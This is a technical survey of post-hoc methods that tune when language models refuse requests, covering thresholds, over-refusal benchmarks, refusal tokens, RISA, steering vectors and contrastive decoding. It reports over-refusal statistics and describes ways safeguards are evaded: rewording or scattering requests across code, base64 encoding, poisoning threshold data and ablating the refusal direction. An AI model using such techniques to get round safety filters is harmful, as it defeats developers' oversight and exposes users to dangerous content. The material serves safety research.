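# Post-hoc calibration of refusal decisions under distribution shift and adaptive attack

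## How refusal decisions are scored, thresholded and measured

Post-hoc calibration of refusal decisions means adjusting how readily a trained language model refuses requests, without retraining it. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud, and to answer the rest. Training seldom puts the boundary exactly where the developer wants it, and retraining takes time and money, so engineers use quicker and cheaper corrections. They rescale a score for how harmful a prompt looks, move the cut-off on that score, make one output token more or less likely, or shift the model's internal activations while it generates a reply. They fit each correction on a sample of prompts, but users then send different ones, and people who want a forbidden answer keep rewording their requests until they get it.

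### A score and a threshold

A refusal is easiest to analyse as a comparison. Some component assigns the prompt $x$ a refusal score $s(x)$, a number expressing how strongly that component judges that the system should refuse. The system refuses when

$$s(x) \ge t.$$

The number $t$ is the threshold, also called the operating point. Lowering it produces more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

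The score can come from the model's own output probabilities. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, list stock refusal openings such as "I cannot" and "My apologies", compute how likely the model is to produce each one after a given prompt, and add up the probabilities. This score changes before the model's behaviour visibly does. While they fine-tuned a small model to be safer, its refusal probability on ordinary prompts, such as a question about what happens when a hurricane forms, rose to about 10%, although the quality of its replies did not decline.

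A developer can also train the model to output its decision first. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin every refusal with one special token and every answer with another. The probability of the refusal token is the score, and the operator picks the threshold.

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses for harmful content. Many guard models are themselves language models that reply "safe" or "unsafe", and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn that reply into a score by taking the raw outputs $z$ for the two words and normalising them:

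$$s(x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

An activation probe uses even less compute, because it is a small classifier that runs on activations, the numbers a language model already computes internally while processing a prompt. It adds almost nothing to the compute the model uses. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of weights and averages the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

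A model that refuses without an external filter has no explicit score or threshold, but comparing a score with a threshold is still a fair approximation of how it decides. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes a "refusal direction" $R$ by subtracting a model's average activations on benign prompts from its average on harmful ones. It treats the model as refusing whenever $R \cdot a$, the overlap between $R$ and a prompt's activations $a$, exceeds some value $d$. The paper offers this as an aid to intuition, since nobody can sample the whole activation space to check that the boundary is flat.

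Commercial systems combine several of these decisions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six production models and found that refusals came from an input classifier, the model's own reply, or an output filter. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the input classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model wrote 790 refusals, so correcting only the model's own refusals would have left about half the total unchanged.

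### Over-refusal and under-refusal

A system over-refuses when it turns down a prompt it should answer, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. It under-refuses when it answers a prompt it should refuse, such as "How do I kill a person?" The two questions share most of their words, so a score that relies on vocabulary will give them similar values.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including homonyms, figures of speech, video games and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits to the safe ones. Annotators labeled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusal covers replies that object and then help anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%.

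In *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them into harmless ones that still sounded alarming. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts that a model should answer, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so most models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more safe ones.

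Both tests have become less useful with age, though not equally. In Jordan's August 2026 runs, the six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, or one to seven of the 250. A test that small cannot distinguish a false-refusal rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. The same models still wrote refusals to between 6.2% and 32.8% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, but Cui and colleagues chose those prompts because several leading models refused them, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. OR-Bench is also limited by mislabelled prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if one rewrite in ten was still harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed it would be harmful too. A perfect model would refuse these and so show 1.8% over-refusal. The rate would probably be higher on the hard subset, because choosing prompts that models refused concentrates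 the mislabelled ones.

Searching for stock refusal phrases can miscount refusals. In Jordan's data, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two judge models read the replies, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The same search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

### Error rates, ranking and truthful probabilities

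The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a system refuses. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. Each rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Either error rate is nearly useless without the other, since a system that refuses everything has a false-negative rate of zero. For this reason, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts each monitor catches.

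AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination and does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5.

Other measures treat the score as a probability and ask whether it is truthful. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, give the example of a diabetes model that reports a 70% risk: out of 100 similar patients, about 70 should have the disease. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a classifier falls short of this. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, meaning the probability the classifier gives to whichever label it chose, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

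$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score is the average of $(s(x) - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. It penalises both miscalibrated probabilities and poor discrimination, so a change in the score alone is not enough to tell which of the two changed.

The table shows how these numbers can diverge on ten prompts, five harmless and five harmful. It uses a threshold of 0.5 and five equal bins for ECE.

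| Case | Scores of harmless prompts | Scores of harmful prompts | Harmless refused | Harmful answered | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | 0.10, 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Overlapping scores | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

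Both systems refuse three of the five harmless prompts, so a user whose harmless prompt is refused could not tell the systems apart. In the system with the misplaced threshold, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 removes all the errors. In the system with overlapping scores, every threshold produces at least four errors. At 0.15 the system wrongly refuses four harmless prompts, at 0.95 it wrongly answers four harmful ones, and in between it makes both kinds of error.

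The overlapping case also shows that calibration measures can improve while the scores become useless for deciding which prompts to refuse. If an engineer replaces all ten scores with 0.5, the new scores are perfectly calibrated, because half the prompts are harmful. ECE falls from 0.28 to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.30 to 0.25. But AUROC drops from 0.60 to 0.50, because identical scores can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

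Updating a language model can leave a probe's threshold misplaced. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probes or their thresholds. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate on the same prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case, so a developer monitoring only AUROC would not have noticed the problem. The best threshold can also vary widely between datasets. For the malicious-prompt classifiers in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

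Real overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts is just as easy to produce. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) encoded both kinds of prompt in base64, which turns readable text into strings of letters and digits. Every family of internal harmfulness scores then stopped separating the two, and changing the threshold can't restore that separation.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a detector with a high AUROC may still miss most attacks of one family when the operator tolerates few false positives. If 95 of 100 attacks score higher than every harmless prompt, and the other five, all from one family, have the same score distribution as harmless prompts, AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Yet a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches only about 1% of attacks from that family.

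### What "calibrating refusals" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different operations, and a result about one of them often says nothing about the others.

Liu and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that a guard model's probabilities match observed frequencies. They measure expected calibration error (ECE) and test remedies, such as temperature scaling, that rescale the model's confidence. Engineers who build filters often use the word to mean only choosing a threshold. For example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that they "calibrated" the classifiers guarding Anthropic's models, meaning that they set the cut-off so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This procedure would work equally well if the scores were very inaccurate as probabilities.

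In its loosest sense, "calibration" refers to a model's general tendency to refuse. Röttger and colleagues call a model "well-calibrated" if it answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones. Dabas and colleagues describe retraining part of a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts as calibrating its refusal behaviour. Post-hoc correction excludes this retraining because it changes the model's weights, but includes steering, which changes only the activations during generation.

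Where a model exposes no score, signal detection theory still allows an estimate of how much of a change in refusals is mere tendency. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr),$$

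where $d'$ measures separation and $c$ the height of the bar. Take a model that refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones, and another that refuses 84% and 2%. Both have a $d'$ of about 3.05. They discriminate equally well and differ only in $c$, which is −0.53 for the stricter model and +0.53 for the looser one. The formula assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, which may not hold, but it is a better guide than a refusal rate alone.

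The refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model separates risky requests from benign ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave the same protein-design requests to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It ranked the models by Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Nine of the 18 frontier models also tended to hedge and then help with the riskiest requests, which a yes-or-no count of refusals does not capture.

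### How prompts and policies change

A correction fitted on one set of prompts meets others in use. What goes wrong depends on the kind of difference.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. In Pampari and Ermon's notation, $\pi^{tr}(X) \neq \pi^{te}(X)$ while $\pi^{tr}(Y|X) = \pi^{te}(Y|X)$, where $tr$ is the data used for fitting and $te$ is the data seen later. Suppose a company tunes its assistant on general conversation and then sells it to programmers. Questions about killing processes become common. They are still harmless, but many more of the harmless prompts now contain alarming words, so the false-positive rate rises. Covariate shift can also make probabilities inaccurate. In a synthetic example, Pampari and Ermon calibrated a classifier so that 70–80% of the cases it scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, but after a covariate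 shift, nearly all cases in that band were positive. A classifier that had learned the true probability for every input would have stayed calibrated, but real classifiers only approximate those probabilities.

Label shift is a change in the share of harmful prompts while the distribution of prompts within each class stays the same. It arises when a classifier moves from benchmarks, which are often half harmful, to real traffic, which is mostly harmless. If a score of 0.7 is calibrated on a balanced benchmark, the same score in traffic with 1% harmful prompts corresponds to a true probability of about 2.3%, because the odds of 7 to 3 shrink by a factor of 99. The false-positive and false-negative rates at a fixed threshold don't change, because the scores within each class have the same distribution as before. The old threshold can still become a poor choice, since the same false-positive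 rate now produces many more wrongful refusals for each attack stopped.

A change of policy changes which label is correct, even for an identical question. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of bitcoin trading, which an assistant might properly explain where it is legal and decline to explain where it is illegal. If a new policy is stricter about everything, a lower refusal threshold may be enough. But if it forbids bitcoin advice and still permits questions with higher refusal scores, no threshold works, because the scores rank the questions in the wrong order for that policy.

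Real changes mix these types. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports that a change in the share of harmful prompts explained only part of the threshold's drift in its experiments.

### Attackers, and what it means to survive

A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks that weren't designed against the defence being tested. It usually contains jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse) from earlier work on other systems. The test is easy to run and repeatable, and it measures a realistic threat because many people copy jailbreaks from the internet.

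An adaptive attacker tailors a harmful request to the particular defence, looking for a rewording $x'$ that keeps the meaning and satisfies $s(x') < t$. Access to the score makes the search faster, but seeing which attempts are refused can be enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so that each fragment looked harmless to a classifier reading the prompt. If the operator responds by lowering $t$, more harmless prompts are refused and the attacker starts searching again. Ordinary shift does not adapt to the defence in this way, so a low success rate for old jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well the defence would resist a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues therefore report separate error rates for existing jailbreaks and for automated red-teaming (attacks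 that another AI system generates and refines against the defence). An attacker may also target the correction itself. When Shire and Kim added harmful prompts to the benign collection used to reset a threshold, so that they made up 1% of it, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A correction survives a shift or an attack if the system still refuses harmful prompts, and still answers harmless ones, at close to the rates its engineers measured when they fitted the correction. A probe fails this standard if its false-positive rate rises fifteenfold, even if its AUROC stays the same, though a new threshold can repair it. A filter also fails if it treats ordinary users as before but lets reworded attacks through. How close the rates must stay depends on the use. Shire and Kim count a doubling or halving of the false-positive rate as a failure, which is workable for a filter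 meant to flag one harmless prompt in a hundred. An operator can re-measure false positives at any time by running known harmless prompts through the system, but measuring false negatives takes labelled harmful prompts, which don't exist for a new attack until somebody has found it.

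## The lightweight corrections and how each is fitted

Some lightweight corrections need labelled harmful prompts, and some need no data. A more important difference is whether a correction can change how a system ranks prompts. Rescaling applies the same increasing function to every score, so a harmless prompt that scored above a harmful one stays above it. Most steering and decoding methods shift each prompt's score by a different amount, so they can improve or worsen the ranking.

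### Rescaling the score

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration are the same operation with different settings, at least on a score with only two labels. Take a guard model that replies "safe" or "unsafe", and write its score $s$ as log-odds:

$$\ell(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s} = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}.$$

Each method replaces this number with

$$\ell(s') = a\,\ell(s) + b$$

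and has its own way of choosing $a$ and $b$.

Temperature scaling sets $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. An engineer collects labelled prompts that the classifier did not train on and picks the temperature $T$ that minimises the log loss, $-\sum [\,y\log s' + (1-y)\log(1-s')\,]$, where $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt. An overconfident classifier gets a $T$ above 1, which pulls its scores towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.73. No score crosses 0.5, so the system's behaviour changes only if it uses a different refusal threshold. With $T = 2$, a threshold of 0.8 on the new score corresponds to 0.94 on the old one, so an operator who applies the scaling but leaves the threshold at 0.8 will refuse fewer prompts, including fewer harmful ones.

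Platt scaling fits both $a$ and $b$ to labelled prompts, using the same loss. The extra parameter helps with a classifier that leans towards one label, because it can move scores across 0.5.

Contextual calibration estimates the classifier's bias without labels. The engineer replaces the prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A", records the score $c$, and sets $a = 1$ and $b = -\ell(c)$. If the classifier gives "N/A" a score of 0.7, the correction lowers a score of 0.7 to 0.5 and a score of 0.8 to 0.63. The method assumes that an unbiased classifier would score a meaningless prompt at 0.5. This is doubtful for harmfulness, since a meaningless prompt is harmless. Suppose a good guard model gives "N/A" a score of 0.05. The correction then raises another prompt's score from 0.10 to 0.68, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 starts refusing that prompt.

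Batch calibration replaces $c$ with the average score over a batch of unlabelled prompts. This is reasonable if about half the batch is harmful. In ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the average might be 0.1, and the correction would then raise a score of 0.2 to 0.69. The same prompt's score would stay at 0.2 in a batch with an average of 0.5, so a change in the mix of traffic can change the decision on an identical prompt.

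None of these methods can improve discrimination within a set of prompts that share one $a$ and $b$. As long as $a$ is positive, refusing when $s' \ge t$ is the same as refusing when

$$\ell(s) \ge \frac{\ell(t) - b}{a},$$

which is just another threshold on the original score. Rescaling is still useful if somebody reads the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the cost of a wrongful refusal against the cost of a successful attack.

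### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues got their refusal score by fine-tuning, and only the threshold they then applied to it is post-hoc. They took general conversations from UltraChat, a public training set, and added about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline. CoCoNot covers five kinds of request. Safety is one, and the others include questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. They also added about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble the requests to refuse but deserve an answer. The model learned to open each reply with a refusal token or a respond token, and the system emits the refusal token when

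$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T.$$

The test set had 1,000 CoCoNot prompts to refuse and 379 to answer. A Llama 3.1 70B judge classified which replies were refusals, and its labels matched the researchers' on about 91% of 150 sampled replies. Much of the benefit came from the training, before anyone set a threshold. Adding the tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940. F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of required refusals that the model made. The share of answerable prompts that the model wrongly refused fell from 18.2% to 13.3%.

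Lowering the threshold to $T = 0.1$ made the model refuse more prompts in every category it should refuse, but wrongful refusals rose to 22.8%. F1 was 0.938, no better than without a threshold.

A version with five refusal tokens, one per category, gave finer control. The operator chooses some categories and a threshold $T$. If the most probable refusal token belongs to a chosen category and its probability exceeds $T$, the system emits that token. Otherwise it emits the most probable token of any kind. Jain and colleagues applied $T = 0.1$ to the two categories with the lowest refusal rates. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946. However, they chose the thresholds by sweeping over the evaluation prompts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new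 prompts.

Biasing a token has much the same effect as moving the threshold. The operator adds a constant $\beta$ to the refusal token's raw output before the model converts outputs to probabilities. If there is one refusal token and one respond token, and the system always takes the likelier of the two, it now refuses whenever

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) \ge \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}.$$

A bias of 4 puts that threshold at about 0.018. With this bias on the same two category tokens, Jain and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.943.

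They also checked whether the token's probability matched how often the model refused. Setting the temperature to 2 lowered the expected calibration error between the predicted refusal rate and the replies from 0.27 to 0.23. After they adjusted for the lowest and highest refusal rates the model could reach, the same change lowered the error from 0.13 to 0.08. Part of the remaining error arises because the token does not fully determine the reply. The judge counted 46 of the 323 replies that followed the respond token as refusals.

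The paper came closest to testing unfamiliar prompts with XSTest, which was not used in training. The single-token model fully refused 16.4% of the safe prompts and 90.5% of the unsafe ones. Switching off the refusal token, the control's extreme setting, lowered these rates to 5.6% and 63.5%. Full refusals therefore fell by about 11 percentage points on safe prompts and 27 on unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues assume that the user is not malicious. They note that a user who could insert the respond token could attack the method directly, and say that an API should not give users access to that token.

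### RISA

A threshold on a prompt's score applies whether or not the model would have made a mistake. *RISA* (Response Inspection and Selective Actions; Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model reply first and intervenes only if the reply conflicts with strong evidence about the prompt.

RISA begins by comparing the prompt with a fixed list of patterns. A pattern that indicates a harmless context gives the prompt a score of 0.05, and one that indicates a harmful request gives 0.95. If several patterns match, a fixed priority order determines which score applies. Most prompts match no pattern. The patterns matched 31% of the prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 2% of those from Do-Not-Answer, a similar set.

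For the rest, RISA uses an activation probe, which computes $z = w \cdot h + b$ from the final-layer activations $h$ at the last token of the prompt. Chang and colleagues fitted $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression on 1,188 labelled prompts, separately for each language model. Platt scaling, fitted on another 175 prompts, turns $z$ into a score $V$ between 0 and 1.

RISA ignores the probe if a prompt looks too unlike the training data. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the average and spread of the $j$-th activation in that data, and $d$ the number of activations. The distance is

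$$D = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2,$$

and the cut-off is the 99th percentile of $D$ on the 175 prompts that also served for Platt scaling. Beyond it, if no rule has matched either, RISA abstains and leaves the model's reply alone. The check seldom came into play. It caused abstentions on 4% to 9% of XSTest's safe prompts and on at most 3% of the prompts from any other test set. It is also a crude test of familiarity, because it considers each activation separately and would miss a prompt with an unusual combination of ordinary values.

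The two action thresholds come from conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from held-out examples so that an error rate stays below a set level for new examples of the same kind. Chang and colleagues used 100 harmful and 75 harmless prompts and a target error of 5%. Assume that RISA abstains on none of them. In a class of $n$ examples the rule computes

$$k = \lfloor 0.05\,(n+1) \rfloor.$$

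For the 100 harmful prompts, $0.05 \times 101 = 5.05$, so $k = 5$, and the allow threshold goes just below the fifth-lowest harmful score. For the 75 harmless prompts, $0.05 \times 76 = 3.8$, so $k = 3$, and the refusal threshold goes just above the third-highest harmless score.

The error bounds follow from counting. The 100 harmful scores divide the number line into 101 gaps, and a new harmful prompt of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of them. Five gaps lie below the fifth-lowest score, so the chance that the new prompt falls in the allow range is at most 5/101, or about 5.0%. By the same reasoning, the chance that a new harmless prompt falls in the refusal range is at most 3/76, or about 3.9%. If the two classes separate very well, the thresholds come out in reverse order, and RISA swaps them. This makes both ranges smaller, so the bounds still hold. The bounds apply only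 to prompts drawn from the same distributions as the calibration prompts, and they limit how often a score falls in the wrong range, not how often the final reply is wrong.

RISA then chooses an action:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{regenerate} & \text{if the model refused and } V \le \tau_{\text{allow}},\\ \text{enforce a refusal} & \text{if the model answered and } V \ge \tau_{\text{refuse}},\\ \text{preserve the reply} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

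Regenerating means running the same model again with a safety-guidance prompt. Enforcing means replacing the answer with a fixed refusal.

The tests covered three small models and three sets of harmful prompts. The share of prompts correctly refused rose in all nine combinations, by 0.12 to 0.44. The table gives this share before and after the correction.

| Model | HarmBench (harmful) | Do-Not-Answer (harmful) | OR-Bench (harmless) | XSTest safe prompts |
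|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.94 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 → 0.95 | 0.55 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.46 | 0.07 → 0.13 |

RISA's largest gain probably reflects little added safety. Before the correction, Llama-3.2-3B refused only half of the Do-Not-Answer prompts, but two judge models found just 3% of its replies unsafe, so most of the answers that RISA replaced were probably harmless. The HarmBench results are better evidence of added safety, because the share of unsafe replies from the same model fell from 29% to 2%.

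Over-refusal did not improve consistently. Only two of the six changes on harmless prompts were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, with over-refusal falling for Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench and rising for Llama-3.2-3B on XSTest. RISA is better at adding refusals than at removing them because substituting a fixed refusal always produces a refusal, while a regenerated response can still be a refusal. For Qwen3-4B, RISA regenerated responses to 84 of the 200 OR-Bench prompts. Regeneration alone lowered the refusal rate from 0.55 to 0.45, so it changed the outcome for only about 20 of those 84.

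Most of the gain on harmful prompts came from the probe's discrimination. Its AUROC on the evaluation prompts was 0.98 to 0.99, and RISA without the rules matched the full system in eight of the nine harmful combinations. Moving the threshold helped much less. When Chang and colleagues raised the refusal threshold from 0.70 to 0.95, with the allow threshold at 0.15, over-refusal fell by at most 0.03, while correct refusals on Do-Not-Answer fell by 0.10 to 0.17.

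Chang and colleagues do not test RISA against an attacker who adapts to it. Their threat model describes a user who submits a harmful prompt, not one who revises it after a refusal. An adaptive attacker would need wording that matches no harmful pattern and lowers the probe's score. An unusual prompt that pushes the activations past the familiarity cut-off makes RISA abstain, so it would also work if the model itself would answer it.

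### Adding and removing vectors

Steering changes the model's own decision by altering its activations. The basic recipe uses the refusal direction, or refusal vector: the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Let $\hat r$ be that vector scaled to length one and $x$ the activations at some layer. Adding the vector,

$$x' = x + \alpha \hat r,$$

makes the model refuse more. If refusal really depends on a linear boundary, as Dabas and colleagues picture it, this adds the same amount to every prompt's score and so works like a lower threshold. Removing the vector,

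$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x),$$

subtracts however much of $\hat r$ the prompt's activations contain, and that amount varies from prompt to prompt.

Removing the general refusal vector stops a model from refusing most harmful prompts. When Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed it from Llama 2 7B in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, the model's compliance with harmful prompts rose from 2.3% to 93%. After Chang and colleagues removed it from their three models, the models refused between 0% and 22% of HarmBench prompts.

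Wang and colleagues wanted a vector that carries only false refusals. They took 128 "pseudo-harmful" prompts, alarming but harmless, from OR-Bench's hard subset. They subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts to get a false-refusal vector $w$. Removing $w$ directly was still far too blunt, and compliance with harmful prompts rose to 46.1%. The two vectors overlap, so they first subtracted the part of $w$ that lies along the true refusal vector $v$ (scaled to length one):

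$$w' = w - \lambda\, v\,(v \cdot w).$$

When $\lambda = 1$, $w'$ is orthogonal to $v$, so removing $w'$ does not change $v \cdot x$ at the layer both vectors come from. This preserves the activity most closely tied to true refusals at that layer.

The vectors come in many versions, one for each layer and for several token positions, and Wang and colleagues kept the most effective. They measured the odds that the model's first token belongs to a refusal,

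$$\log \sum_{t \in R} p_t - \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t,$$

where $R$ is a set of refusal-related tokens such as "Sorry". They chose the vector that lowered this number most on 32 further prompts, after discarding any that disturbed the first-token probabilities too much. An engineer can build the subtraction into the model's weights without any training, and the corrected model then costs no more to run.

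The correction worked best on prompts like those that supplied the vector. On held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, compliance rose by 13 to 51 percentage points across all five models. In Llama 2 7B, it rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. On 66 difficult safe prompts from XSTest, the gains were between 1.5 and 29 points. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, changes ranged from a 1-point drop to a 6-point rise. Compliance with harmful prompts changed by less than 4 points in every model, although it more than tripled in Llama 2 7B, from 1.6% to 5.4%.

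Choosing a $\lambda$ below 1 makes the model more permissive. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at $\lambda = 1$, answered with warnings at 0.8, and simply answered at 0.6. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.8 raised compliance from 65.6% to 89.8% on the OR-Bench prompts and from 5% to 9% on the harmful prompts of JailbreakBench. Wang and colleagues also tried adding back some of the true refusal vector. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, compliance fell to 1% on JailbreakBench, but it also fell to 19.5% on OR-Bench, which removed nearly all of the benefit.

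### Energy Landscape Steering

A single vector pushes every prompt along the same line, whereas Energy Landscape Steering uses a small neural network to choose a direction for each activation. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from a medical safety dataset and stored its activations. They labelled activations as good if the model had answered a harmless prompt or refused a harmful one, and as bad if it had done the reverse.

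They then trained a network $E$ that assigns each activation a number, which they call its energy, so that bad activations get high values and good ones low values. For one good activation $h^+$ and $N$ bad ones $h_i^-$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau}}{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-E(h_i^-)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss penalises mistakes. The loss is small when the good activation has much lower energy than the bad ones. While the language model writes its reply, the method moves each activation downhill:

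$$h' = h - \eta\,\nabla E(h).$$

An activation on a flat part of the landscape hardly moves, so ordinary prompts should be unaffected. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate network for every layer and used those that did best on validation data. For each model, they tuned the step size $\eta$, the number of steps per token and the number of layers. They settled on three steps per token in 15 layers for Llama 3.1 8B, and ten larger steps per token in three layers for Qwen3 1.7B.

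On OR-Bench's hard subset, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose from 57.3% to 82.6%. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 10% on JailbreakBench and went from 10.7% to 9.4% on a second harmful set. Llama 2 7B's compliance rose from 14.8% to 78.4%, compared with 65.5% for single-vector removal. Accuracy on general-knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. The networks were trained on medical prompts quite different from the test prompts, so these gains are more convincing than gains on held-out prompts from the same dataset would be.

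The reported results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Jiang and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", both to label the training activations and to score the results. The networks could have learned partly to steer the model away from those phrases. A judge that read the replies would show how much of the gain is real. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on a fixed dataset may not handle new jailbreak tactics, though they say that retraining takes only minutes. They also report favourable results against multi-turn jailbreaks.

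### Adaptive contrastive decoding

A correction can also adjust token probabilities, which requires no access to activations and no training examples. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found that a model that wrongly refuses usually still assigns some probability to a helpful opening. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Qwen3 8B assigned 60.8% to "I", the start of a refusal, and 0.41% to "Sure".

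Their method runs the model twice on the same prompt, once as usual and once with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!", written $p^*$ below. Let $f$ be the model's raw outputs for the next token, $x$ the user's prompt and $y_{<n}$ the reply so far. The difference between the two runs shows which tokens belong to refusing:

$$\Delta P_n = \text{softmax}\bigl(f(\cdot \mid p^*, x, y_{<n}) - f(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\bigr).$$

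The method then adds this distribution to the token scores or subtracts it from them:

$$P^{\text{new}}_n = P(\cdot \mid p^*, x, y_{<n}) + \alpha\, I_n\, \Delta P_n, \qquad I_n = \pm 1.$$

The sign depends on how much the two runs agree. Qi and colleagues take the refusing run's most likely token, find its rank in the ordinary run, and require $1/\text{rank}$ to be at least 0.9. Only rank 1 meets this threshold, so both runs must have the same most likely token. The ordinary run must also give that token at least 0.9 times the probability that the refusing run gives it. If both conditions hold, the method adds $\Delta P_n$, which reinforces the refusal. Otherwise it subtracts $\Delta P_n$. The method acts only on the first few tokens of a reply and uses $\alpha = 4.5$.

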